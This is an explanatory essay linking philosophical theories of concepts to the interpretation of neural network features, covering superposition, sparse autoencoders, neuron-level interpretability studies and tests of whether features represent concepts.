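# Theories of Concepts as Guides to Reading Neural Network Features

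## What a feature is and what a theory of concepts must explain

In neural network research, a feature is a unit of a model's internal representation that seems to stand for something, such as birds, the French language, or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers look for features because engineers choose how a language model learns to predict text, but training sets its billions of internal numbers, and nobody knows beforehand what any of them does. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by examining the inside of the network. Researchers commonly isolate a feature, collect the texts on which it is strongest, and label it in ordinary words.

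Philosophers and psychologists use the word "concept" for whatever in a thinker corresponds to a word like "bird". For decades they have disagreed about what concepts are, whether they have parts, and what makes a concept one of birds and not of something else. A researcher who labels a feature "bird" raises some of the same questions, usually without intending to.

### From text to directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a learned table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector at every token position. The vector at any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,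 2026) explains. Some additions come from attention, which carries information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can depend on "river" earlier in the sentence. Others come from small networks that transform each position separately.

For a given input, a network computes a list of numbers at each position, called an activation. An activation with two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Real models have thousands of numbers per position, but the geometry is the same. A direction is a vector in this space, usually scaled to length one. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far an activation extends along a direction. For example, the activation (3, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the direction (1, 0).

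The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sums of directions, each standing for one feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote it in the form that most later work follows:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ a fixed offset that is the same for every text, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ the strength of that feature on this text. Most of the $f_i$ are zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should reveal that the text concerns tennis, mentions two particular players, describes a championship match in England and reports a decisive win. These take only a handful of features, and the many others, such as those for cats or algebraic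 geometry, have strength zero.

Researchers do not yet know how much of a network fits this picture. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best way to represent every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change a model's output in the expected way. These findings support the weak version. Some representations curve through several dimensions or spread over interacting subspaces, which is evidence against the strong version. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, which seems the right level of trust.

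### More features than dimensions

Two directions are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, which means that moving along one doesn't change the measurement along the other. A space can hold only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, but a model with a few thousand dimensions seems to distinguish far more things than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

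*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. In order around the pentagon, they represent bird, water, French text, sport and prices. The bird direction is (1, 0), and the water direction is about (0.31, 0.95). If a text is about birds with strength 2, the reading along the bird direction is 2, as it should be, but the reading along the water direction is 0.62 even though there is no water in the text. Researchers use the term "interference" for this unwanted reading. A threshold can remove it, since 0.62 is well below 2.

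Suppose a French text about birds activates both features at strength 2. Twice "bird" plus twice "French text" is (0.38, 1.18), which is 1.24 times "water". A text mildly about water would produce the same activation, so no method of reading the activation could tell the two apart. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

It also depends on having many dimensions. Overlaps are large in a plane, but in 4,096 dimensions two random directions typically have a dot product of around 0.016. *Representational Capacity* (2026) connects the hypothesis to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical result that allows the number of nearly orthogonal directions to grow exponentially with the dimension. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions are needed to read features back.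 Suppose at most $k$ features are active, none with strength above 1, and the tolerated error in each measurement is $\epsilon$. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\epsilon/k$, the total interference from the active features stays below $\epsilon$. For a fixed error, random directions meet that condition for $m$ features once the number of dimensions reaches the order of $k^2 \log m$. Since $m$ enters only through its logarithm, a modest increase in width allows a huge increase in the number of features. The $k^2$ comes from reading features with plain dot products, and Garg and colleagues proved that no method limited to these can do much better. Nonlinear methods need a width that grows only in proportion to $k$.

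All this shows that superposition is possible, but it remains a hypothesis that large language models use it. The usual evidence is that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the same paper, Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, never present together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network's average prediction error is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026),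 in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add a geometric example in which orthogonal feature directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes, so that each neuron responds to several features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

In the pentagon the directions were given. In a real model a researcher has only the activations and has to estimate both the directions and the strengths. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of many. Each of its units is a latent. It works in two steps. The encoder computes the strengths,

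$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b) + b_e\big),$$

where $W_e$ is a learned table of weights with one row per latent, $b_e$ is a learned threshold for each latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

to give $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation.

In the earlier bird text example, suppose the offset $b$ is (1, 1), so that the activation is $x = (3, 1)$. Each encoder row is 1.5 times the corresponding direction, and each threshold term is −1. Subtracting the offset from the activation leaves (2, 0), and the five latents have the following values.

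| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (2, 0) | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2 |
| water | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.62 | 0 |
| French text | (−0.81, 0.59) | −1.62 | 0 |
| sport | (−0.81, −0.59) | −1.62 | 0 |
| prices | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.62 | 0 |

For "water" the sum is 1.5 × 0.62 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so ReLU sets it to zero. The decoder returns (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 1), the original activation. The match is exact because the numbers suit a strength of 2; at other strengths this encoder would produce some error.

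Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variation in each one unexplained.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which directions to learn. Training adjusts all its weights to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

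$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Counting the active latents would penalize activity more directly, but the count does not change when a latent shifts slightly, so it gives training no slope to follow. The second term also makes every strength come out a little too low. For example, if the true strength is 2 and only one latent is active, $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage. One keeps the $k$ largest latents, commonly between 32 and 150, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty.

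Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activations, and focused mostly on a run with 4,096. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

Peng and colleagues have since proved something that bears on this. Suppose activations really are sparse sums of well-spread directions, and suppose the features occur in rich enough combinations. Then the decomposition is unique among the economical ones: any dictionary with fewer directions must, for some texts, use at least twice as many of them at once. Their illustration is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the single word "sidewalktree". The coinage saves a word until the person needs to describe a tree standing alone.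 The theorem is conditional, as they stress, and does not establish that language models contain such features. (Their word "atomic" has no connection with the philosophical atomism described below.)

The phrase "the direction of a feature" can refer to two different vectors. For each latent, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder row that detects it and a decoder column that writes it, and the two need not point the same way. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the directions that write "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet both features can be read perfectly because the vector that reads each one is orthogonal to the vector that writes the other. Bricken and colleagues call the decoder column the direction, and most researchers follow them.

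### What philosophers mean by a concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three views of what a concept is. On the first, concepts are mental representations, which are particular items in a thinker's mind that stand for things and help to cause further thoughts. For example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and so comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, she can take this step because her beliefs share recurring parts, DAVE, CATHY, BEN and TALLER. (Capitals mark a concept, as opposed to a word or a thing.) Recurring parts would also explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that most people believe zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though they have never had a representation of this. He also pointed out that we can sensibly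 describe a chess program as thinking it good to get its queen out early, even when nothing in the program represents this. Similarly, a model's behaviour alone may not show that it has a particular feature.

The second view holds that concepts are abilities. To have the concept CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw some inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued for this view with a regress. If an inner item explained what a word means, that item would itself need a meaning, and the explanation would never end. Critics reply that the view does little to explain how thinking proceeds or why we can have an unlimited number of thoughts.

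On the third view, concepts are the meanings of words, which are abstract objects. Different meanings can pick out the same thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man, but someone who knows both names may not know that Orwell is Blair. Christopher Peacocke has argued that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire, and that such concepts can hardly be items in anyone's head. Defenders of the first view answer by distinguishing types from tokens. The word "chair" is one type, and each spoken instance of it is a token. In the same way, they argue, a type of representation can exist before anyone's mind contains a token of it. They also ask how a mind could grasp an object that neither causes anything nor is caused by anything.

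The first view, that concepts are mental representations, is the best one to use for reading features. It is the default in cognitive science, and it treats a concept as something one could in principle locate, measure on a given occasion and change to see what follows. Researchers can do all three with a feature. The other two views fit features less well, because an ability belongs to a whole system and an abstract object has no location. Laurence and Margolis (1999) observe in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that a theorist who accepts representations in the head can also accept abstract meanings that sort them into types.

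Features may fail to meet one standard for concepts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a concept must be usable in deliberate thought, and many theorists add that it must combine freely with other concepts. English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having a concept of either. A latent that fires on every mention of birds might likewise detect those mentions without being a concept. Interpretability researchers tend to set a lower standard. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

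The same encyclopedia distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it. My neighbour and an ornithologist may share the concept BIRD but store very different information with it. Psychologists have mostly studied the stored information, and philosophers what the concept refers to, and some of their disagreements arise because they use the word "concept" for both.

Concepts also differ in size. Lexical concepts, such as BIRD, WALK and BACHELOR, correspond to single words. Others are complex, such as BLACK CAT or NOCTURNAL ANIMALS THAT LIVE IN TREES. A representation that expresses a whole proposition is too large to count as a concept. On some theories, even a lexical concept such as BACHELOR has parts, or constituents, just as BLACK CAT does. Psychologists often call these parts "features", but they are not the same as the features of a network. Theorists disagree about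 what it means for a concept to have a part. It may mean that the part occurs whenever the whole does, or only that the thinker is disposed to infer one from the other.

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. Different concepts can have the same extension. GOLD and ELEMENT WITH ATOMIC NUMBER 79 apply to the same substance, but a person can have the first concept without the second. "Applies" also has two senses. BIRD applies to a penguin because penguins are birds, whatever anyone thinks. A person, however, applies BIRD to something by judging it to be a bird, and that judgment can be wrong. The two senses are hard to distinguish for a feature. If a "bird" feature is active on a text about bats, the activation may be an error, or the feature's true extension may be flying animals rather than birds.

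### What a theory of concepts must explain

A theory of concepts has to account for at least five things.

- Categorization. People sort things into kinds, quickly in some cases and after reflection in others, and some members of a kind strike them as better examples than others.
- Reference. A concept is about some things and not others, and stays about them through a good deal of error. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles still has thoughts about arthritis.
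- Combination. Concepts make up larger ones, and the results follow patterns. A thing made only of plastic parts must be plastic, but a thing made only of small parts need not be small.
- Learning. People acquire many of their concepts, generally from the right experiences. They get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from pickles, and this needs explaining too.
- Sharing. Two people can have the same concept, and so can one person at different times, even though no two people believe all the same things.

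The list is close to one that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called non-negotiable. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, and Stainton and Viger (2000), both reviewing Fodor's 1998 book on concepts, report his five conditions: concepts must be mental particulars, things must fall under them, and they must be compositional, in many cases learned, and public. The first condition is the same as the working view. The larger difference between the lists concerns categorization. Fodor complained that cognitive science had focused on how people sort things and neglected how concepts combine. Keil and Wilson partly agree, but they deny that Fodor's own theory explains combination any better. The complaint also applies to interpretability, where the easiest thing to check about a feature is which texts activate it. That gives evidence about sorting but does little to answer the other four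 questions.

Four theories have dominated the debate. According to the classical theory, a concept encodes necessary and sufficient conditions for its application, as BACHELOR might encode being unmarried and being a man. According to the prototype theory, a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties typical of that concept's instances, so a penguin can be a bird without flying. The theory theory holds that concepts relate to one another as the terms of a scientific theory do, so the content of BIRD depends on its role in a person's beliefs about living things. Conceptual atomism holds that concepts expressed by single words have no semantic structure and get their content from their relation to the world, roughly as a name tag does.

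### What the label "bird" leaves open

The word "feature" covers several kinds of object, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use it both for the internal item that does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for what the item represents, its content. Suppose a latent is active on text about birds and a researcher labels it "bird". The latent's direction in activation space is the vehicle, and birds, or the property of being a bird, are the content the label attributes to it. Using "feature" only for the vehicle removes this second ambiguity, but we still have to explain what gives the vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues ask, for example,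 what would make a representation one of cats as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things.

Existing definitions are of limited help. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes Freiesleben's definition, under which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Both conditions take the concept for granted. To apply the first, one must already know what counts as an instance of BIRD, and the four theories disagree about that.

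So the label is compatible with at least four claims. The latent might mark texts that meet some set of conditions for being about a bird. It might measure how closely the thing described resembles a typical bird, in which case a penguin should activate it less strongly. Its content might depend on its connections to other features, such as those for eggs, flight or descent, and change if those connections changed. Or it might be a tag that birds reliably activate, with no internal structure. The usual evidence for a label is a list of the texts that activate the latent most strongly, which does little to decide between these claims because all four are consistent with a list headed by sparrows and robins.

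## Choosing the unit to read and checking that it represents something

Before a theory of concepts can help interpret a feature, a researcher has to choose which unit inside the model to read. "The bird feature" might be a single neuron, one latent of a sparse autoencoder, several latents together, or a subspace of several dimensions. The researcher then has to check that this unit represents the concept it is labeled with.

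### Neurons, latents and larger units

A neuron here is one hidden unit of the small networks that transform each position separately. At each position it computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the running total that later layers read. So a neuron, much like a latent, has a condition under which it is active and a direction that it writes. Unlike a latent, which belongs to the autoencoder and may match nothing the model uses, a neuron is part of the model, and switching it off changes what the model computes.

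Many researchers still preferred latents because neurons seemed too muddled to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. For each latent in a random sample, they searched all earlier layers for the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with it. That correlation was 0.3 or lower for 82% of the latents, so the autoencoder was not just rediscovering neurons. They also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

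Sometimes a single latent is too small a unit. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. They point out that latents can identify something jointly, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A latent can also be too large a unit, so adding latents does not always bring the dictionary closer to the model. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. An autoencoder with spare capacity may learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "red circle", and miss the six directions that the network uses.

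A subspace is the right unit when several dimensions have to be read together. The tip of a clock's hour hand has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and neither alone gives the hour. A 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, argued that it matters little whether features are one-dimensional as long as representations behave linearly, in which case most existing methods can be adapted to features of several dimensions.

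### The 2026 case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

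Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models for the difference, and attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata says the 90% figure is imprecise because it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single job.

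In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues give firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic even by this standard.

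In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons write as well as what activates them. They interpreted the written vectors with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

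One of their examples shows why the output matters. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases its output adds "John", so the neuron seems to stand for the name rather than for any person who has it. Judged by its inputs alone, it would look polysemantic.

A sparser model can still leave a researcher with more neurons to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a team posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stop its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining one prediction completely would therefore require far more reading in the largest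 model. This doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, which concerns how many jobs each neuron has and which inneratom-ai plan to test separately.

The results for neurons are good enough that latents should no longer be the automatic choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder latents do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that chosen neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons make sense for studying what a model computes, since they are part of the computation. A latent may still be the better unit for something that many neurons write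 together.

### Sensitivity, specificity and causal use

The same three checks apply to any unit's label. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call them sensitivity, specificity and causal efficacy. A feature is sensitive to birds if it is active when the text concerns birds. It is specific to birds if it is strongly active only then. It has causal efficacy if changing it changes the model's behaviour as we would expect from the label "bird".

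The first two can be written as conditional probabilities. Let $f$ be the strength of the feature, $t$ a threshold, and $C$ the event that the text really concerns the labelled thing:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(f > t \mid C), \qquad \text{specificity} = P(C \mid f > t).$$

Interpretability researchers want to know how likely a concept is to be present when a feature is active. In medicine, "specificity" means something else, how often a test stays negative on healthy people. The two measures differ greatly for rare concepts. Suppose that 100 passages in a million mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a feature is active on 90 of them and on one in a thousand of the rest. The feature stays silent on 99.9% of the irrelevant passages, but it is still active on about 1,000 of them and only 90 relevant ones, so a passage that activates it has about an 8% chance of mentioning the bridge.

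### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature of 2024 was a latent in the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The texts that activated it most strongly nearly all referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. But a feature for bridges, or for famous landmarks, would also be active on those texts.

To test how specific the latent was, Templeton and colleagues drew about 1,000 of its activations, at all strengths, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text matched the label. At high strengths, all the texts matched closely. If the feature stood for bridges in general, texts about the Brooklyn Bridge should have appeared there too. At low strengths, the texts included similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might reflect the model's confidence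 or how central an example is. Alternatively, the autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, nearby directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Their check of sensitivity was much more basic, as they acknowledge. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example this latent was the strongest on average. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. These results show that the latent doesn't only detect the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". They don't measure how often it misses less direct references, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as direct as a reference can be.

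For the causal test, they clamped the latent, replacing its value with a fixed number while the model ran. At ten times the latent's normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz recall that a public version of the altered model, when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". So the latent affects the model's output and doesn't merely accompany text about the bridge.

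This experiment confirms only part of the feature's causal efficacy, although Beckmann and Queloz take it to confirm the whole. It shows the effect of raising the latent to ten times its maximum, which no ordinary text does. To find out whether the model relies on the feature when it processes text about the bridge, one would set the latent to zero on such texts and see what the model can no longer do.

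Templeton and colleagues examined a less famous latent in the same work more thoroughly. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to one programming language. It was inactive on misspellings in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, so it was not limited to typos. When they raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Each test text differed from the earlier ones in a way that separated two possible labels, which is a better method than collecting more examples that fit.

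### How automatic labels mislead

An autoencoder can have millions of latents, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. Usually, a model first reads texts marked with the feature's strength at each token and writes a short label. A model then receives the label and new, unmarked texts, and predicts the feature's strength at each token. The label scores higher the closer these predictions are to the actual strengths. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both steps, and found that labels for random latents scored significantly better than labels for random neurons.

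If the first stage uses only the strongest texts, the label can be too narrow. In one small model, for example, several latents helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest texts suggested a more specialized role. Most labels also describe only what activates a unit. Shone and Dunlap report that the automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a similar case, in which an automatic tool assigned unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, and the tool had used only the preceding text.

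A high score can also come from an easy test. With the labels that Tigges and colleagues generated, a model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is useful, but few random passages mention any bridge, so the label "bridges" would probably do as well on such a test as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Passages about other bridges would make a harder and more informative test. Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. When they removed a neuron and put in the values that its description predicted, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage for strong activations. A model given only the descriptions could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

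Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The resulting latents often get about the same scores on the usual summary metrics as latents from a trained network, perhaps because some of the structure in text survives a random transformation. A good average score for a whole dictionary is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

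Sensitivity is the hardest check to automate. To measure it, someone has to collect texts that fit the label without being influenced by the feature's known examples. As Templeton and colleagues note, a feature may also represent something more specific than its label, in which case it won't activate on many texts that fit the label. A low sensitivity score might therefore mean that either the feature or the label is poor.

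### Fodor's conditions as tests for a network

Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), ran a more systematic check than any of these. They turned Fodor's conditions on concepts into tests that a network could pass or fail. They used artificial images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A dax, for example, was a horizontal row of ovals that had clean edges. They therefore knew exactly which simpler concepts each class should contain.

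They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained and two trained from scratch. Simple linear classifiers, called probes, read the class, layout, shape and edge from each network's activations. To remove a concept, they found the direction $w$, of length one, that best separated its instances, and subtracted the activation's extent along it:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\, w.$$

They left out Fodor's condition that many concepts are learned, since hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. The other four became these tests.

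| Fodor's condition | What the network had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Things fall under concepts, and people share them | Name images by the right visual properties | About 98% correct |
| Concepts are constituents | Represent "vertical" so that one probe finds it in classes the probe never saw | Passed; about 75% correct after the least varied training |
| Concepts are constituents | Keep shape and edge readable after the removal of layout | Largely passed |
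| Concepts are mental causes and effects | Stop using layout to name images after its removal | All five networks failed |

The first result weakened when Lovering and Pavlick correlated colour with class during training. When 99% of daxes were one colour, the pretrained networks correctly classified 75% of the images that broke the pattern, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

The failure on causality is the most important result for reading features. After layout was removed, a probe could no longer find it, yet the system still named the images as if the layout information were still there. If a network carries the same information in two places, a probe may read one while the final decision depends on the other. Lovering and Pavlick suggest a related explanation, that the network forms a separate representation of the whole combination and uses that to choose the name. In either case, finding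 "horizontal" with a probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found.

The removal method may also be at fault. It removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and the main results come from removing a single direction from the network's final output. Removing more directions damaged every concept, including those that should have been left intact. Lovering and Pavlick also looked at earlier layers to see whether simple concepts combined into complex ones. The networks recognized layout and shape in earlier layers than they recognized a dax. On individual images, however, mistakes about shape seldom coincided with the corresponding mistakes about class until the last layer.

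Later methods let researchers intervene on smaller and better-chosen parts of a network while it runs. They can clamp one latent, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, or switch off particular neurons. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that carry a single step of a model's reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. So some internal representations do have the causal role that Lovering and Pavlick's 2022 test failed to find. However, none of these experiments repeats that test, and they use language models, whereas Lovering and Pavlick used image networks. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls the fact by several paths. This suggests that removing a single direction, as the 2022 test did, was never likely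 to be enough.

### Representations and stand-ins for concepts

All this assumes that a network has representations to find. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends that assumption against the view that language models merely look up stored responses. Machine learning researchers call almost any intermediate state a representation, so Yetman first proposes a stricter standard. An internal state $R$ of a system represents $z$ if $R$ carries information about $z$, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to $z$, and $R$ plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

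"Information" here means mutual information,

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z),$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain a quantity is. The formula gives the amount by which knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about $R$. It is symmetric, so whenever smoke carries information about fire, fire carries as much about smoke, and that is one reason why information alone can't amount to representation. Yetman's own example is a map of Toronto. It carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but someone who navigates with it makes no use of that, so it represents the streets and not the ink. Sensitivity and specificity provide evidence for the first condition, and tests of causal use for the other three.

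The argument against look-up tables comes from cases that no stored table would cover. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on move sequences from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on games from the full range, 99.98% of its moves were legal. In another experiment, researchers gave a model 60 pairings of colour codes with colour names and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The model scored 36% when the researchers rotated all the pairings, which kept the relations between colours but made each pairing unfamiliar, and 13% when they shuffled the pairings randomly.

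Yetman argues that even a looser table, which groups similar inputs and gives them similar outputs, would need stored groupings to compare new inputs with, and that those groupings would be representations. That seems right, but the conclusion is modest. It doesn't establish which unit does the representing, and Yetman takes no position on whether the content concerns the world or only text.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) accepts that networks develop something useful internally but hesitates to call it a concept. Boge defines a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, as something that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in the set but not in at least one task outside it. A network might have a proxy for DOG that works perfectly for sorting photographs but fails when the task depends on the connection between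 dogs and legs or fur. Researchers can therefore expose a proxy by changing the task slightly and looking for missing connections.

Boge's main reason for caution is that people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it to others. A student may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and later connect it with prions and diabetes. Boge doubts that training a network to minimize one fixed measure of error produces this flexibility, but allows that systems with several kinds of input could make talk of concepts more defensible. Such systems are now common, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was. Some readers may also find the definition too broad, since Boge grants that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for PERSON, although its designers put it there. Still, the definition's reference to tasks is worth keeping, because it leads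 to claims that someone can check. For example, "This latent works as a bird detector in English news text" can be tested, and it implies nothing about poetry or bird anatomy.

### Whether a feature has one meaning

Even researchers who label a feature carefully usually assume that it means one thing. The linear representation hypothesis and superposition could both be true even if this assumption were false. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times may keep a count that has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a model kept a similar count along a direction in its activations, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate that direction might find no pattern, or a false one. To find the count's role, the researcher would have to examine how the rest of the model uses it.

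It is also unclear what counts as a single meaning. DOG seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a model should have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders had a single San Francisco latent, and the largest had eleven finer ones in its place. Cammarata found that a small image network might have a single neuron for cars where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

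Sceptics add that a model, like Dennett's chess program, may behave as if it knew something that no feature represents. An accurate catalogue of features could then leave out much of what the model does, which matters to anyone who hopes to show that a model is safe by examining every feature. It matters less to someone who wants to know what one feature represents and can test whether it has a single meaning instead of assuming so.

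The neuron studies attempt such a test and support a modest version of the assumption, that most neurons, when strongly active, do one thing or a few related things. But Tigges and colleagues point out that how many things a neuron does depends on what one treats as a single concept. They cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued in 1985 that similarity alone doesn't hold a concept together and that much of its coherence comes from people's theories about the world. Whether the neuron for "diy" and "do it yourself" has one meaning or two depends partly on which account of concepts one accepts.

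## Reading a feature as a definition

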